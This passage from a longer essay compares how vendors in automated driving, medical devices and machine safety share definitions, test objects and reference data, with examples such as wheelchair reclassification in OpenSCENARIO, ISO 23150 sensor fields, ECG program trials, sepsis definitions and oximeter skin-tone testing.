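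A related ASAM project, OpenXOntology, defines central concepts such as road users and lanes in a formal ontology so that ASAM's standards can share them. The ontology makes a mapping easier to write and to check by machine, but it cannot add distinctions that the original labellers did not record.

ASAM is reclassifying wheelchairs as vehicles as it harmonises its own names. Its *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* is part of OpenSCENARIO, a format for describing traffic situations in simulations. In version 1.0, the enumeration had three categories: pedestrian, wheelchair and animal. The release candidate for version 1.4 keeps "animal" and marks "wheelchair" as deprecated, which means that files may still use it but new ones should not. ASAM instructs users to describe a wheelchair as a vehicle instead.

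The mapping here is clear, since one category moves as a whole, but someone has to apply it to the test program as well as to the files. Suppose a vendor's test program selects every scenario with a pedestrian in it. After the vendor converts its files, the program would skip scenarios in which the only person is in a wheelchair. The car would then face fewer tests with wheelchair users than before, even though every file would be correct under the new standard.

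ISO 34503, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2023, is a taxonomy for the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a vendor designs its system to work. It covers scenery, environmental conditions such as rain, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. ISO 34504, from 2024, provides tags for categorising test scenarios. With common tags, a regulator could ask two vendors for their results in every scenario that involves a pedestrian at night. The results would be comparable only if both vendors had tagged cases such as a man with a bicycle in the same way.

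### A common message between sensor and car

A modern car may have a camera from one supplier and a radar from another. A *fusion unit* combines their data into a single model of the surroundings. Without a common format, engineers have to adapt the unit to each new sensor. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), the first part of the ISO 23150 series, argues that a standard interface would reduce this work and let suppliers of both sensors and fusion units reuse their development and validation.

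The second part, ISO 23150-2, covers reports about whole objects. ISO published it on 29 June 2026, and together with the other new parts it replaces a single standard from 2023. Its final draft, which went to a vote in February, divides the world into potentially moving objects, road objects such as markings, static objects and free space. A parked car is a potentially moving object even if it has not moved since the sensor first recognised it. For each potentially moving object, ISO specifies which fields a sensor has to send:

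| Field | Status | What it would contain for the man with the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Existence probability | Mandatory | How likely it is that there is an object at all |
| Object ID and age | Mandatory | A number for tracking him, and how long the track has existed |
| Classification type | Mandatory | One or more classes, such as pedestrian, or "unknown" |
| Classification confidence | Mandatory | A confidence for each class |
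| Position | Mandatory, except for height | Where he is relative to the car |
| Bounding box | Conditional, relevant for cameras | His length, width and height |
| Grouping ID | Optional | A link to another object, such as the bicycle |
| Data on persons | Optional | His role, gestures, posture, gaze and accessories |

Reporting an object's existence separately from its class is useful for safety. A camera might report a 0.98 probability that an object exists, with a confidence of 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "bicycle". The fusion unit can then treat something solid as almost certainly present while keeping both classes open. The software in the Tempe crash switched between classes instead.

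The value "unknown" extends this to objects that the sensor cannot classify. The car's maker decides how the car responds to such a report. Autoware's *Road User Stop* module, for example, has its setting for unknown objects off by default, so a valid report of an unknown object would not make that module stop the car. A different planner might brake for anything in its path.

The data on persons would help most with unusual cases, but a supplier can leave all of it out and still conform. A sensor that reports this data must give the person's role and a confidence in that role. It may also report what the person is doing, what they are carrying, whether their eyes are open, and how long they have been looking at the car.

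The format also allows more than one description of the man. A sensor could report a single pedestrian, two objects with a common grouping ID, or a bicycle with a person attached. Two suppliers might choose differently, and the fusion unit would then have to match both descriptions to the same man. Engineers still have to compare the suppliers' outputs, but the standard has narrowed the problem because they now know which fields to compare.

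The interface specifies the fields' names, their format and which are compulsory. ISO 23150-1 also defines terms for the types of road user. These are the first two grades of a shared definition, a common name and a common text. Whether two sensors give the same result for a particular person depends on their networks and training data. The message has no entry for a person the sensor has missed, not even "unknown", which a sensor can use only for something it has detected. A report of free space might give a partial check, if the sensor leaves a gap where the missed person is standing.

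Two conforming sensors can also report the same number for detections that are not equally reliable. Autoware's older detector, which stores its network's raw score as "existence probability", shows how easily this can happen. Within one car, the carmaker can manage the gap because it chooses the sensors, can record thousands of hours with them, and can measure how often a reported 0.9 is right. It can then correct each supplier's figures before combining them.

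### Acting on another car's classification

A carmaker has no such control when the report comes from a competitor's vehicle. Standards bodies have still defined messages for such reports, because one car can often detect objects that another cannot. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, specified its collective perception service in 2023. SAE International, a US engineering association, published J3224, its standard for sharing sensor data, in 2022. Both let a vehicle broadcast the position, movement and class of the objects it has detected.

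Suppose a lorry hides the man with the bicycle from B's car, so the car's only information about him is a report from A's car, which has a clear view. If A classifies him as a cyclist, B's car may predict that he will cross at a cyclist's speed. The work B's engineers did to define and detect pedestrians makes no difference until he comes into view.

The two standards also sort people differently. ETSI classes a dismounted cyclist as a pedestrian and puts wheelchair users in the same profile as cyclists and scooter riders. SAE's main list has only four entries (vehicle, vulnerable road user, animal and unknown), though further fields can record how a person is moving. A gateway could use those fields to translate most SAE messages into ETSI's classes, but without them it could not distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist.

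An object's class can determine how often a car reports it. Under rules that ETSI proposed in 2019, a car would include people and animals in its messages about every half-second. It would include other objects once they had moved more than four metres, had noticeably changed speed or direction, or had not been reported for a second. If A's classifier mistook a slow-moving person for another kind of object, B's car would receive updates about that person less often.

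Thresholds cause a further problem because the sender applies its own first. Suppose A's car broadcasts only objects it is at least 50% sure about, and B's car brakes for anyone it considers at least 10% likely to be in its path. If A's car is 30% sure about the man, it sends nothing, and B's car never receives the report that would have made it brake. B's car also cannot tell whether silence means that the road is empty, that A's car has no view of it, or that A's car detected something but didn't report it. Messages can describe the area that the sender's sensors cover, which helps with the second possibility but not the third.

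Reports from two cars may confirm each other less than they seem to. If two classifiers each miss a visible person 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person 0.25% of the time. If both cars use the same supplier's network and always miss the same people, the figure is 5%. A receiver would need to know who made each sender's software to allow for this common-mode failure, which also affected TCAS.

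A cautious car could slow down for a pedestrian reported by another vendor's car but infer nothing from the absence of a report. Pedestrians missed by the other vendor would then do no harm to its decisions, because it would drive as if it had received no message, and false alarms would only cause some delay. The car would lose part of the benefit of these messages, though, because it could never go faster in response to a message that the road ahead is clear. Competing vendors' cars mostly do not rely on each other yet, so vendors could still agree on how to interpret these messages before anyone's safety depends on them.

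### A class of their own for cyclists

In 2021, Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, and the League of American Bicyclists, an advocacy group, published six guidelines for how automated vehicles should treat cyclists. The first is that cyclists should be a distinct class of object, because they behave differently from pedestrians and scooter users, and that systems therefore need to learn to recognise them from a varied set of labelled images. Waymo endorsed the guidelines. Argo AI closed in 2022.

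This is an unusual case of road users helping to choose a vendor's classes, which is roughly what Dobbe and colleagues ask for. The road users' demand is also modest. Waymo's public dataset meets it by giving cyclists their own class and grouping scooter riders with pedestrians. Cityscapes does not, because its "rider" class combines cyclists with people on scooters, skateboards and horses.

SemanticKITTI has a "bicyclist" class, so it meets the wording of the guideline, but it would count the man pushing his bicycle as a cyclist and Waymo's dataset would not. The guideline's reason for a separate cyclist class is how cyclists move. By that reasoning, a man who is walking probably belongs with the pedestrians until he gets on. A developer could reasonably reply that he may get on at any moment, and that the system should be ready for him to do so.

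Having the class also doesn't guarantee that the software will use it well. Uber's software in Tempe had a class for bicyclists and still failed to predict the woman's path.

### What UN rules require

United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries use to approve new models, deal with classes of object by specifying how a vehicle must behave around them. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Even there, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of the car at no more than 5 km/h, if the expected point of impact is within 0.2 metres of the car's centre line.

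A manufacturer can pass this test with any set of classes, whether the car recognises a pedestrian or simply stops for a solid object of unknown type. This makes the requirement easy to apply to competing vendors, but it covers only the kind of pedestrian represented in the test. Stopping for an upright adult on foot doesn't show that the car will stop for someone in a wheelchair.

The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, which a working party approved in January 2026, is much broader. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer has to support its claims with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. The system has to detect and respond to the objects and events that matter for driving in its operational design domain, including people wherever it may encounter them.

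By this standard, a car's list of classes cannot excuse it for driving into the man with the bicycle, because a careful driver would have stopped for him however he was classified. But the safety case may still miss this failure. Each manufacturer chooses much of the testing that supports its safety case, and one that has never thought of people pushing bicycles as a separate kind of road user may not think to test for them.

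## Medical devices: agreed definitions and reference cases

Competitors share definitions more extensively in medicine than in road transport. Regulators in many countries agree on which products count as medical devices and therefore need approval. Researchers have separately collected patients' recordings on which they can test any company's program to see what the device detects.

### What counts as a device

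The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of regulators, including those of the US, the European Union, Japan and China, that tries to align their rules. Three of its definitions bear on AI:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Medical device | An article, possibly software, that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and that does not work mainly as a drug does |
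| Software as a medical device | Software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device |
| Machine-learning-enabled medical device | A medical device that relies on machine learning for some or all of its intended purpose |

A phone app that uses a neural network to check photographs of moles for cancer meets all three definitions. A hospital monitor with a built-in neural network meets the first and last but not the second, because its software is part of the hardware.

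IMDRF took its definition of a medical device from its predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force. IMDRF defined "software as a medical device" in 2013 and machine-learning-enabled devices in 2022. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices*, an official of South Korea's drug safety ministry chaired the group behind the 2022 document, and the group's members came from both regulators and industry. IMDRF took some of the terms from the task force's documents and from international AI standards, and wrote or discussed others itself.

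Later documents reuse these definitions. IMDRF (2025), a set of principles for good machine-learning practice, cites the 2013 and 2022 definitions alongside documents on risk categories, quality management and clinical evaluation. The consultancy Emergo by UL found that the principles match those of the US, Canadian and British regulators except for minor differences in wording. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) repeats the definition of a machine-learning-enabled device and warns that generative AI may need extra consideration.

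All three definitions depend on what the maker intends the product to do. An official can usually apply them by reading the maker's claims, without running the product, which probably made them easier to agree on. Relying on intent also limits what the agreement achieves, because two heart monitors can both be medical devices in every member country and still give different results on whether a particular patient's heartbeat is irregular.

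Lawmakers also change the definitions when they write them into law. The EU's version adds prediction and prognosis of disease to the list of medical purposes. Since 2016, US law has excluded from its definition of a medical device some software that gives clinicians recommendations, as long as they can independently review the basis for each one. The same program may therefore need approval in the EU but not in the US. If it gave 20 wrong recommendations in each place, the European regulator might receive 20 reports and the American one none.

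For products that count as devices, the forum publishes common codes for *adverse events*, incidents in which a device harmed someone or might have. Separate lists cover the fault, the component, the patient's symptoms, the consequences for the patient, and the maker's investigation. The people who counted Waymo's school-bus incidents had no such codes. A person still has to choose the code, and two people may code the same incident differently.

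### Nine programs and 1,220 patients

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A program that interprets ECGs generally has one part that finds and measures the waves and another that makes a diagnosis from the measurements (Kors, 1992). Two vendors' programs can therefore disagree because they measure a wave differently or because they apply different rules to the same measurement.

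A European project called Common Standards for Quantitative Electrocardiography built reference cases for measurement and diagnosis. For measurement, a panel of cardiologists marked where the ECG waves began and ended. For diagnosis, the project needed patients whose condition was known from evidence other than their ECG.

*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on ECGs from 1,220 people. Of these people, 382 were controls, and the rest had damage from a heart attack (infarction), a thickened heart chamber (hypertrophy), or both. The researchers compared every interpretation with a clinical diagnosis that doctors had made independently of the ECG.

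| Measure | Median program | Median cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy detected | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy detected | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Anterior infarction detected | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Inferior infarction detected | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| Total accuracy | 69.7% | 76.3% |

The best programs performed almost as well as the best cardiologists. A buyer could not have learned this from the programs' diagnostic labels, because a good program and a poor one can both print "anterior infarction".

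The independent diagnoses matter because the median cardiologist was wrong about nearly a quarter of the cases. If the researchers had used cardiologists' readings as the correct answers, a program would have scored well for copying the cardiologists' mistakes and lost points for correcting them. Most driving datasets have this weakness, because their labels come from people looking at the same recordings as the software.

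The low figures for right ventricular hypertrophy are probably due as much to the limits of the ECG as to its readers. If a thickened chamber leaves little trace in the recording, better agreement on the definition of "thickened" will not help anyone detect it. The mix of patients was also artificial. More than two-thirds had one of the disorders, so the same programs would have a different overall accuracy in a clinic that sees mostly healthy people.

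The project also gave a reason to keep several programs. Kors, van Herpen and colleagues (1992) reported in *Improvement of automated electrocardiographic diagnosis by combination of computer interpretations* that combining the results of the project's programs worked better than any one program. That can only happen if the programs make some of their mistakes on different patients. The results could be combined because they used common diagnostic categories.

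### Scoring a heartbeat at a time

Programs that monitor heart rhythm have to classify each beat. The US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) publishes EC57, a method for testing these programs. An early edition, AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST-segment measurement algorithms* (1998), notes that annotated databases have made it possible to test different algorithms on the same data.

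The best-known of these databases comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital. It has 48 half-hour recordings with about 110,000 labelled beats. At least two cardiologists labelled each recording independently and then resolved their disagreements. To test an algorithm, an engineer runs it on the recordings and matches each beat the algorithm reports to a labelled beat within 150 milliseconds of it. For each type of beat, the engineer calculates sensitivity (recall) and positive predictivity (precision).

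EC57 emphasises results for each recording because totals can hide failures on individual patients. Suppose one patient has 910 ventricular ectopic beats (early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers) and nine others have 10 each. An algorithm that finds all 910 and none of the other 90 has a sensitivity of 91%, yet it misses every ectopic beat in nine of the ten patients. Wheelchair users in nuScenes are likewise too rare to affect a detector's average score.

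A second comparison covers runs of consecutive ectopic beats, which can be more dangerous than isolated ones. If an algorithm misses the fourth beat in a run of six, it finds 83% of the beats but reports a run of three and a pair, so a doctor would not learn that six occurred in a row.

EC57 makes vendors' results comparable but does not set a passing score. The Boston recordings it relies on date from the 1970s, and anyone can download them, so a developer may have tuned an algorithm to the same recordings used to test it.

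The latest edition of the test method is AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012), which the association reaffirmed in 2020. But the equipment standards are changing. The International Electrotechnical Commission is drafting a single standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), for diagnostic ECG machines, bedside monitors and wearable recorders. The draft reached formal comment and voting in mid-2026, and European comments closed on 16 September. According to CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, it would replace separate standards for diagnostic and monitoring equipment.

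### When companies labelled their own evidence

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was investigating whether antidepressants caused suicidal thoughts or behaviour in children and adolescents. Most of its evidence came from trials sponsored by drug companies, and events in these trials were labelled inconsistently. In one trial, events that suggested suicidality were labelled "emotional lability". In another, a patient who slapped herself in the face was counted as having attempted suicide.

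The FDA commissioned researchers at Columbia University to reclassify the events. They defined eight categories, which separated suicide attempts from suicidal thoughts, self-injury without intent to die, and accidents. They also widened the search beyond the events the companies had flagged, to include all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events. The wider search produced 427 reports from 25 trials.

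The researchers removed from each report the drug and company names, the company's label, and any sign of whether the patient had received the drug or a placebo. Someone who knew which patients had taken the drug might have judged their reports differently without meaning to. Nine experts on suicide then classified the reports, with three experts assigned to each. All three agreed from the start on 366 of the 427 reports and settled the rest by discussion.

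| Cases | Companies | Columbia's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly suicidal | 114 | 128 |
| Suicide attempts | 78 | 34 |

The experts added 26 possibly suicidal cases that the companies had labelled as something else, and removed 12. They rejected 45 of the companies' 78 suicide-attempt labels and added one. The companies and the experts agreed less on suicide attempts (kappa 0.53) than on the broad category of possibly suicidal cases (kappa 0.77). The companies had received no definitions, so the comparison shows what happens without a common text, not that their staff were careless or dishonest.

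The FDA then had four of its reviewers, none a suicide specialist, take the same training and classify a sample in which difficult cases were over-represented. They agreed with the experts on 89% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.84. Other people could therefore reproduce the labels when given a written definition, worked examples and training.

For its main analysis, the FDA used four of Columbia's categories, which the National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010) lists as completed suicide, attempts, preparatory acts and suicidal ideation. The new classifications gave a lower and more precise estimate of the risk than the companies' had. Across 24 trials with 4,582 patients, those on an antidepressant were still about twice as likely as those on a placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour (risk ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in the trials died by suicide.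 In October 2004, the FDA ordered its strongest kind of warning for the drugs' labels.

Doctors kept prescribing the drugs during the time it took to reclassify the events. The Carlat Report's *Suicide Risk and Antidepressants* recounts that the British regulator had advised against most of these drugs for depressed children in December 2003. An FDA reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, had also concluded that there was a risk, but his superiors doubted the coding of the events and barred him from presenting his findings at a hearing in February 2004. The reclassified data later also suggested a risk. When a preliminary result suggests harm, a regulator could reasonably issue a provisional warning while it reclassifies the events.

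The FDA went on to require Columbia's categories in trials of many other drugs. Sheehan, Giddens and Sheehan argue that problems in the FDA's later classification could still make data hard to compare between trial sites and over time. The first Sheehan has an interest in the question because he developed a competing scale, but the objection is fair, because labels can be reproducible and still divide up the cases badly.

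### Sepsis, where the definition moved

Columbia's experts classified old events under a definition that did not change. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a harder case because the medical profession has changed how it defines the term.

A consensus conference in 1991 defined sepsis as infection plus at least two signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a pulse above 90, fast breathing, or an abnormal white blood cell count. The definition was easy to apply, but it was both too broad and too narrow. A large US study found that nearly half of patients on ordinary hospital wards had two of the signs at some point. In a study of intensive care in Australia and New Zealand, one in eight patients with infection and organ failure had fewer than two of the signs.

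In 2016 an international task force redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from a dysregulated response to infection. In practice, a doctor looks for an infection and a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades how well six organ systems are working. The change reclassifies patients in both directions:

| Patient with an infection | 1991 definition | 2016 definition |
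|---|---|---|
| Temperature 38.5 °C, pulse 100, organs working normally | Sepsis | Not sepsis |
| No signs of inflammation, but creatinine (a measure of kidney function) has risen from 1.0 to 2.5 mg/dL | Not sepsis | Sepsis |

The same classifier output can be correct under the 1991 definition of sepsis and wrong under the 2016 one. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with infections, 400 have sepsis by the 1991 definition, 250 by the 2016 definition, and 200 by both. Judged by the 2016 definition, a classifier that reproduces the 1991 definition perfectly would detect 200 of the 250 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 80%, and half of its 400 alarms would be false. A rival trained on the 2016 definition would score far better than this classifier in a test that used that definition, and far worse in a test that used the 1991 one.

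Unlike the ECG researchers, the task force had no independent diagnosis to check its criteria against, because no test establishes that a patient has sepsis. It chose among candidate criteria partly by how well they predicted death or a long stay in intensive care, which suits a definition meant to identify the sickest patients. Some doctors objected to requiring organ damage before the label applies, since the purpose of recognising sepsis is to treat it early. The American College of Chest Physicians declined to endorse the new definition, and the US government kept criteria based on the older one in its measure of hospitals' sepsis care. As in Fuller's argument about the memorial truck, the right boundary depends on what the label is for.

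The dispute has affected the evaluation of commercial software. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis warning model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model detected only a third of the patients with sepsis. The researchers defined sepsis from clinical measurements, while Epic had developed the model partly from billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for. This difference could explain part of the poor result, but hospitals had bought the model to warn them about sick patients.

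A vendor can limit the damage from a changed definition by storing the measurements behind each label and the version of the definition that produced it. If the definition of sepsis changes, the vendor can then use stored temperatures and creatinine levels to relabel every patient, which it couldn't do if the database held only "sepsis: yes". Carmakers can protect themselves in the same way by recording finer classes of road user.

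### Oximeters that pass the test

Nobody disputes what pulse oximeters should measure. These devices, usually clipped to a finger, shine light through the skin to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. The estimate is called SpO₂. A laboratory can measure the true value, SaO₂, from a sample of arterial blood.

The standard measure of accuracy is the root mean square error over n pairs of readings:

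A_rms = √( Σ(SpO₂ − SaO₂)² / n )

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended an A_rms (root-mean-square error) of no more than 3 percentage points for an ordinary finger-clip oximeter, tested on at least ten healthy people, including at least two who were "darkly pigmented". In 2020, doctors at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed an acceptable-looking 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. Patients whose oxygen level is lower than the display shows may not receive supplemental oxygen in time.

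A device can pass even if it reads too high for people with darker skin. Suppose its readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The errors average zero for eight participants with lighter skin and +3 points for two with darker skin. The mean squared error is 2² = 4 in the first group and 3² + 2² = 13 in the second. Over all ten people it is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 13 = 5.8, so A_rms, the square root, is 2.4 and the device passes. For the two people with darker skin alone, A_rms would be 3.6.

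Even with more dark-skinned participants, the test would still have to compare skin-tone groups. If people with dark skin supplied a third of the readings, A_rms would rise only to about 2.6.

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that would replace the 2013 guidance, compares average error between groups with different skin tones. It recommends at least 150 participants and 3,000 pairs of readings. The difference between groups must be less than 3.5 percentage points where true oxygen saturation is between 70% and 85%, and less than 1.5 points above 85%. The device in the example, with its 3-point difference, might pass in the lower range but would fail in the upper one.

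To compare the groups, the FDA first had to define them. "Darkly pigmented" had left each manufacturer to decide who qualified, and an expert panel advised the agency in 2022 to standardise how studies assess skin. The draft combines a human judgement with a measurement. A person first matches each participant's forehead to one of the ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which the draft divides into three groups (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). At least a quarter of participants must fall into each group. An instrument also measures the skin's lightness, L*, and its yellowness, b*, from which researchers calculate the *individual typology angle*:

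ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Darker skin has a lower individual typology angle (ITA). At least half of the darkest group must have an ITA of −50° or less, so a manufacturer can't fill that group with people whose skin is barely dark enough to qualify.

The third edition of the international oximeter standard, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), moves in the same direction. Published in April, it requires more participants and a more even spread of skin pigmentation, lowers the permitted A_rms, and makes manufacturers determine how the average error varies with a factor such as pigmentation.

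The US FDA has not finalized its draft guidance on oximeters, and even the final version would only be a recommendation. The guidance was on the agency's list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the FDA will publish it if it has the resources.

Manufacturers' response to the 2013 guidance suggests that a recommendation may have little effect. The trade magazine Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A manufacturer might have tested a diverse group without mentioning it, so the figures don't show how many ignored the advice, but buyers could not tell from the summaries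 either. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* says a group of doctors consider the new draft a great step forward but think it could have unintended harmful effects unless the FDA refines it. They note that the first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old.

According to Healthcare Dive, the draft also excludes oximeters sold for "general wellness", which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online. The maker's stated purpose determines whether the limits on bias apply, so two oximeters with the same sensor could face different tests. People with dark skin who check their oxygen at home are not protected by the better test if their oximeter is sold as a wellness product.

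### What medicine had to work with

The successful cases benefited most from having independent evidence to check the device against. A blood sample shows whether an oximeter is wrong, and the clinical diagnoses in the 1991 study did not depend on the ECG. Carmakers can check whether a solid object was in the road by comparing sensors or sending someone to look, but they have no such check for whether a man pushing a bicycle should count as a pedestrian. A birth certificate would settle a chatbot user's age, but the company rarely has one. Only human judgement can determine whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, so that question resembles sepsis more than oximetry.

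Medicine, unlike pedestrian detection, also had a profession with established categories. Cardiologists diagnosed infarctions long before any program did, and a vendor that invented its own categories would have struggled to sell to them. Putnam called this kind of reliance on experts to settle what a term applies to the "division of linguistic labour".

Access to the underlying records mattered too. The FDA could ask the makers of all nine antidepressants for accounts of individual patients, and Columbia's experts could then apply one definition to every account. NHTSA obtained comparable evidence about school buses only by investigating a single company. Chatbot developers keep their users' conversations private and have good reasons not to hand them over, so an outside panel could not easily relabel them, even for a question as serious as how a chatbot judges a user's risk of suicide.

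Finally, the devices gave answers that a tester could compare directly. An oximeter displays a number, and a rhythm algorithm chooses one label from a short list for each beat. Two chatbots answering the same patient may each write several paragraphs, which a person or another classifier must interpret to determine whether the chatbots agree. Medical regulators have not solved this problem either. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI, including before they go on sale.

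## Machine safety: test objects and measured limits

A safety device on an industrial machine either stops the machine or lets it run, which is a much simpler output than a chatbot's. This simplicity has let standards bodies avoid defining "person". They certify a sensor by checking that it detects a particular test object, and they express "hurt" as a force in newtons. Other standards for machines and AI define terms, which are easier to agree on but determine less of what a product will do.

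### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish Guide 51, which covers how committees should write about safety in standards. ISO 12100 sets the basic vocabulary for machinery.

| Term | Guide 51 (2014) | ISO 12100 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | Physical injury or damage to health |
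| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A potential source of harm |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The probability of harm combined with its severity |

If a robot knocks over a tank of solvent in an empty building, it causes harm under Guide 51 but not under ISO 12100. Both documents give hazard and risk matching definitions based on harm, so these words also cover different cases. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and ties tolerable risk to society's current values. Two vendors could adopt this definition and tolerate very different risks.

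ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, does the same for AI. It defines "ground truth" as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and a note adds that the label need not match the real world. If vendor A's labellers mark the man pushing his bicycle as a pedestrian and vendor B's mark him as a cyclist, each label is ground truth for that vendor's network under this definition.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers have blurred the distinction between system requirements and safety, which safety engineers rely on. (The paper appeared on a preprint server only in June 2026.) A *system requirement* states what a system should do to satisfy its makers or users. Khlaaf counts *value alignment*, the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, as a system requirement. Safety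 means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, even when it does exactly what its makers intended.

Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 m/s². A car could always reach the correct lane and still force other drivers to brake hard.

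An alignment researcher could reply that human values include not forcing other drivers to brake hard, so a properly aligned car would meet both requirements. Khlaaf answers that even a system with well-intentioned goals needs a separate risk assessment, because a complex system can cause harm that nobody foresaw. This is a good argument about procedure but a weaker one about meaning, since a risk assessment also depends on somebody's values to decide which harms count. For competing vendors, the 2 m/s² figure may be the most useful part of the example, because an outsider can measure a driver's deceleration without knowing how the vendor's software classified that driver.

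### A formal ontology of norms

The most ambitious attempt to standardise robot vocabulary is IEEE 7007-2021, from the engineering association IEEE. It extends an earlier robot ontology, IEEE 1872, which NIST's *Standard Knowledge for Robots* credits to 166 experts from 23 countries. IEEE 7007 contains a small top-level ontology and four others, on norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency, and ethical violations.

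The working group wrote its definitions as axioms in the Common Logic Interchange Format, a notation for first-order logic that software can read. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, explain that the standard treats every norm as a "method", meaning a description of a process. In this notation, that commitment would read:

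(forall (x) (if (Norm x) (Method x)))

Every norm is therefore also a method, and a program can infer this without using the English meaning of either word.

Houghtaling and colleagues work through an example in which a robot advises a team evacuating people from a flood. One of its norms forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. They write it as a rule that, slightly simplified, says:

Area(a) ∧ unsafe(a) ∧ destination(e, a) ∧ constrains(n, e) → activated(n) ∧ disabled(e)

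Here a is an area, e is a planned evacuation, and n is the norm. Suppose the robot plans to send residents to a school field that its database lists as unsafe. All four conditions on the left then hold, so the software records in the database that the norm is active and that the robot may not recommend this evacuation.

The rule depends on the entry unsafe(a), but the standard doesn't explain how a robot should derive it from a camera image or a water gauge. The ontology represents perception as a "situation", a collection of things and relations that the agent has already recognised. If A's robot records a field as unsafe at 30 cm of water and B's does so at 60 cm, then at 45 cm the same rule blocks the evacuation for A's robot and allows it for B's. A missed detection is also dangerous. If no one has recorded the field as unsafe, the rule doesn't apply and the evacuation stays available,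 however deep the water is.

The same gap appears when a robot breaks a norm. The standard has a class for an "ethical behavior monitor", which detects violations, and further classes for assigning responsibility afterwards. In one example, a care robot fails to give its user medicine on time, a human operator notices, and the responsibility falls on the company that designed the robot. The axioms rule out assigning responsibility to an autonomous system acting alone, so the standard takes a position on a question that philosophers still dispute, but it leaves detecting the violation to the monitor.

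Houghtaling and colleagues write that the standard prescribes neither particular norms nor a way to implement them. Many developers would also have to translate the axioms into the more widely used Web Ontology Language, which is less expressive and can't represent some of them exactly. Two vendors could both build on the standard but run different subsets of it.

A shared vocabulary would still help after an accident. If both robots used it in their records, an investigator could see at once that A's database contained unsafe(field) and B's did not, and would know to examine perception rather than the rule.

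The standard has few known uses. *Managing Safety and Ethical Norm Violations in Robotic Industrial Cells* (Barros, Santos dos Reis and colleagues, 2025) bases a system for industrial robots on it. *Beyond Industry* (Prestes and Houghtaling, 2025) reports that people have cited the standard well outside the usual settings for technical standards. However, Prestes and Houghtaling both helped write the standard, and a citation does not show that any robot runs on it. IEEE (2021) lists a further project, P7007.1, which would add an ontology of risks from AI systems.

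### A cylinder in place of a person

Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that halts as soon as it detects movement nearby, and describe it as following a simple ethical norm. The norm is trivial to write, so almost all of the difficulty lies in the detection, which standards for protective sensors address.

A *light curtain* sends parallel beams across an opening and stops the machine when something blocks one. A *safety laser scanner* sweeps a beam around and uses the reflected light to measure the distance to objects. IEC 61496 covers both. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, adopts IEC 61496's definition of a detection zone as the "zone within which a specified test piece is detected". IEC 61496 contains no definition of a person for the sensor to apply.

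The test piece for a light curtain is an opaque cylinder, typically 14 mm in diameter for a curtain meant to detect fingers and 30 mm for one meant to detect hands. A scanner depends on reflected light, and a worker may be wearing black trousers, so the scanner has to detect a test piece that reflects only about 1.8% of the light. For detecting a whole body, the largest permitted test piece is 200 mm across, according to *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

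This approach helps with the premise p → p_A, that whenever a person is there, the vendor's device reports one. It splits the premise into two claims that engineers can check separately:
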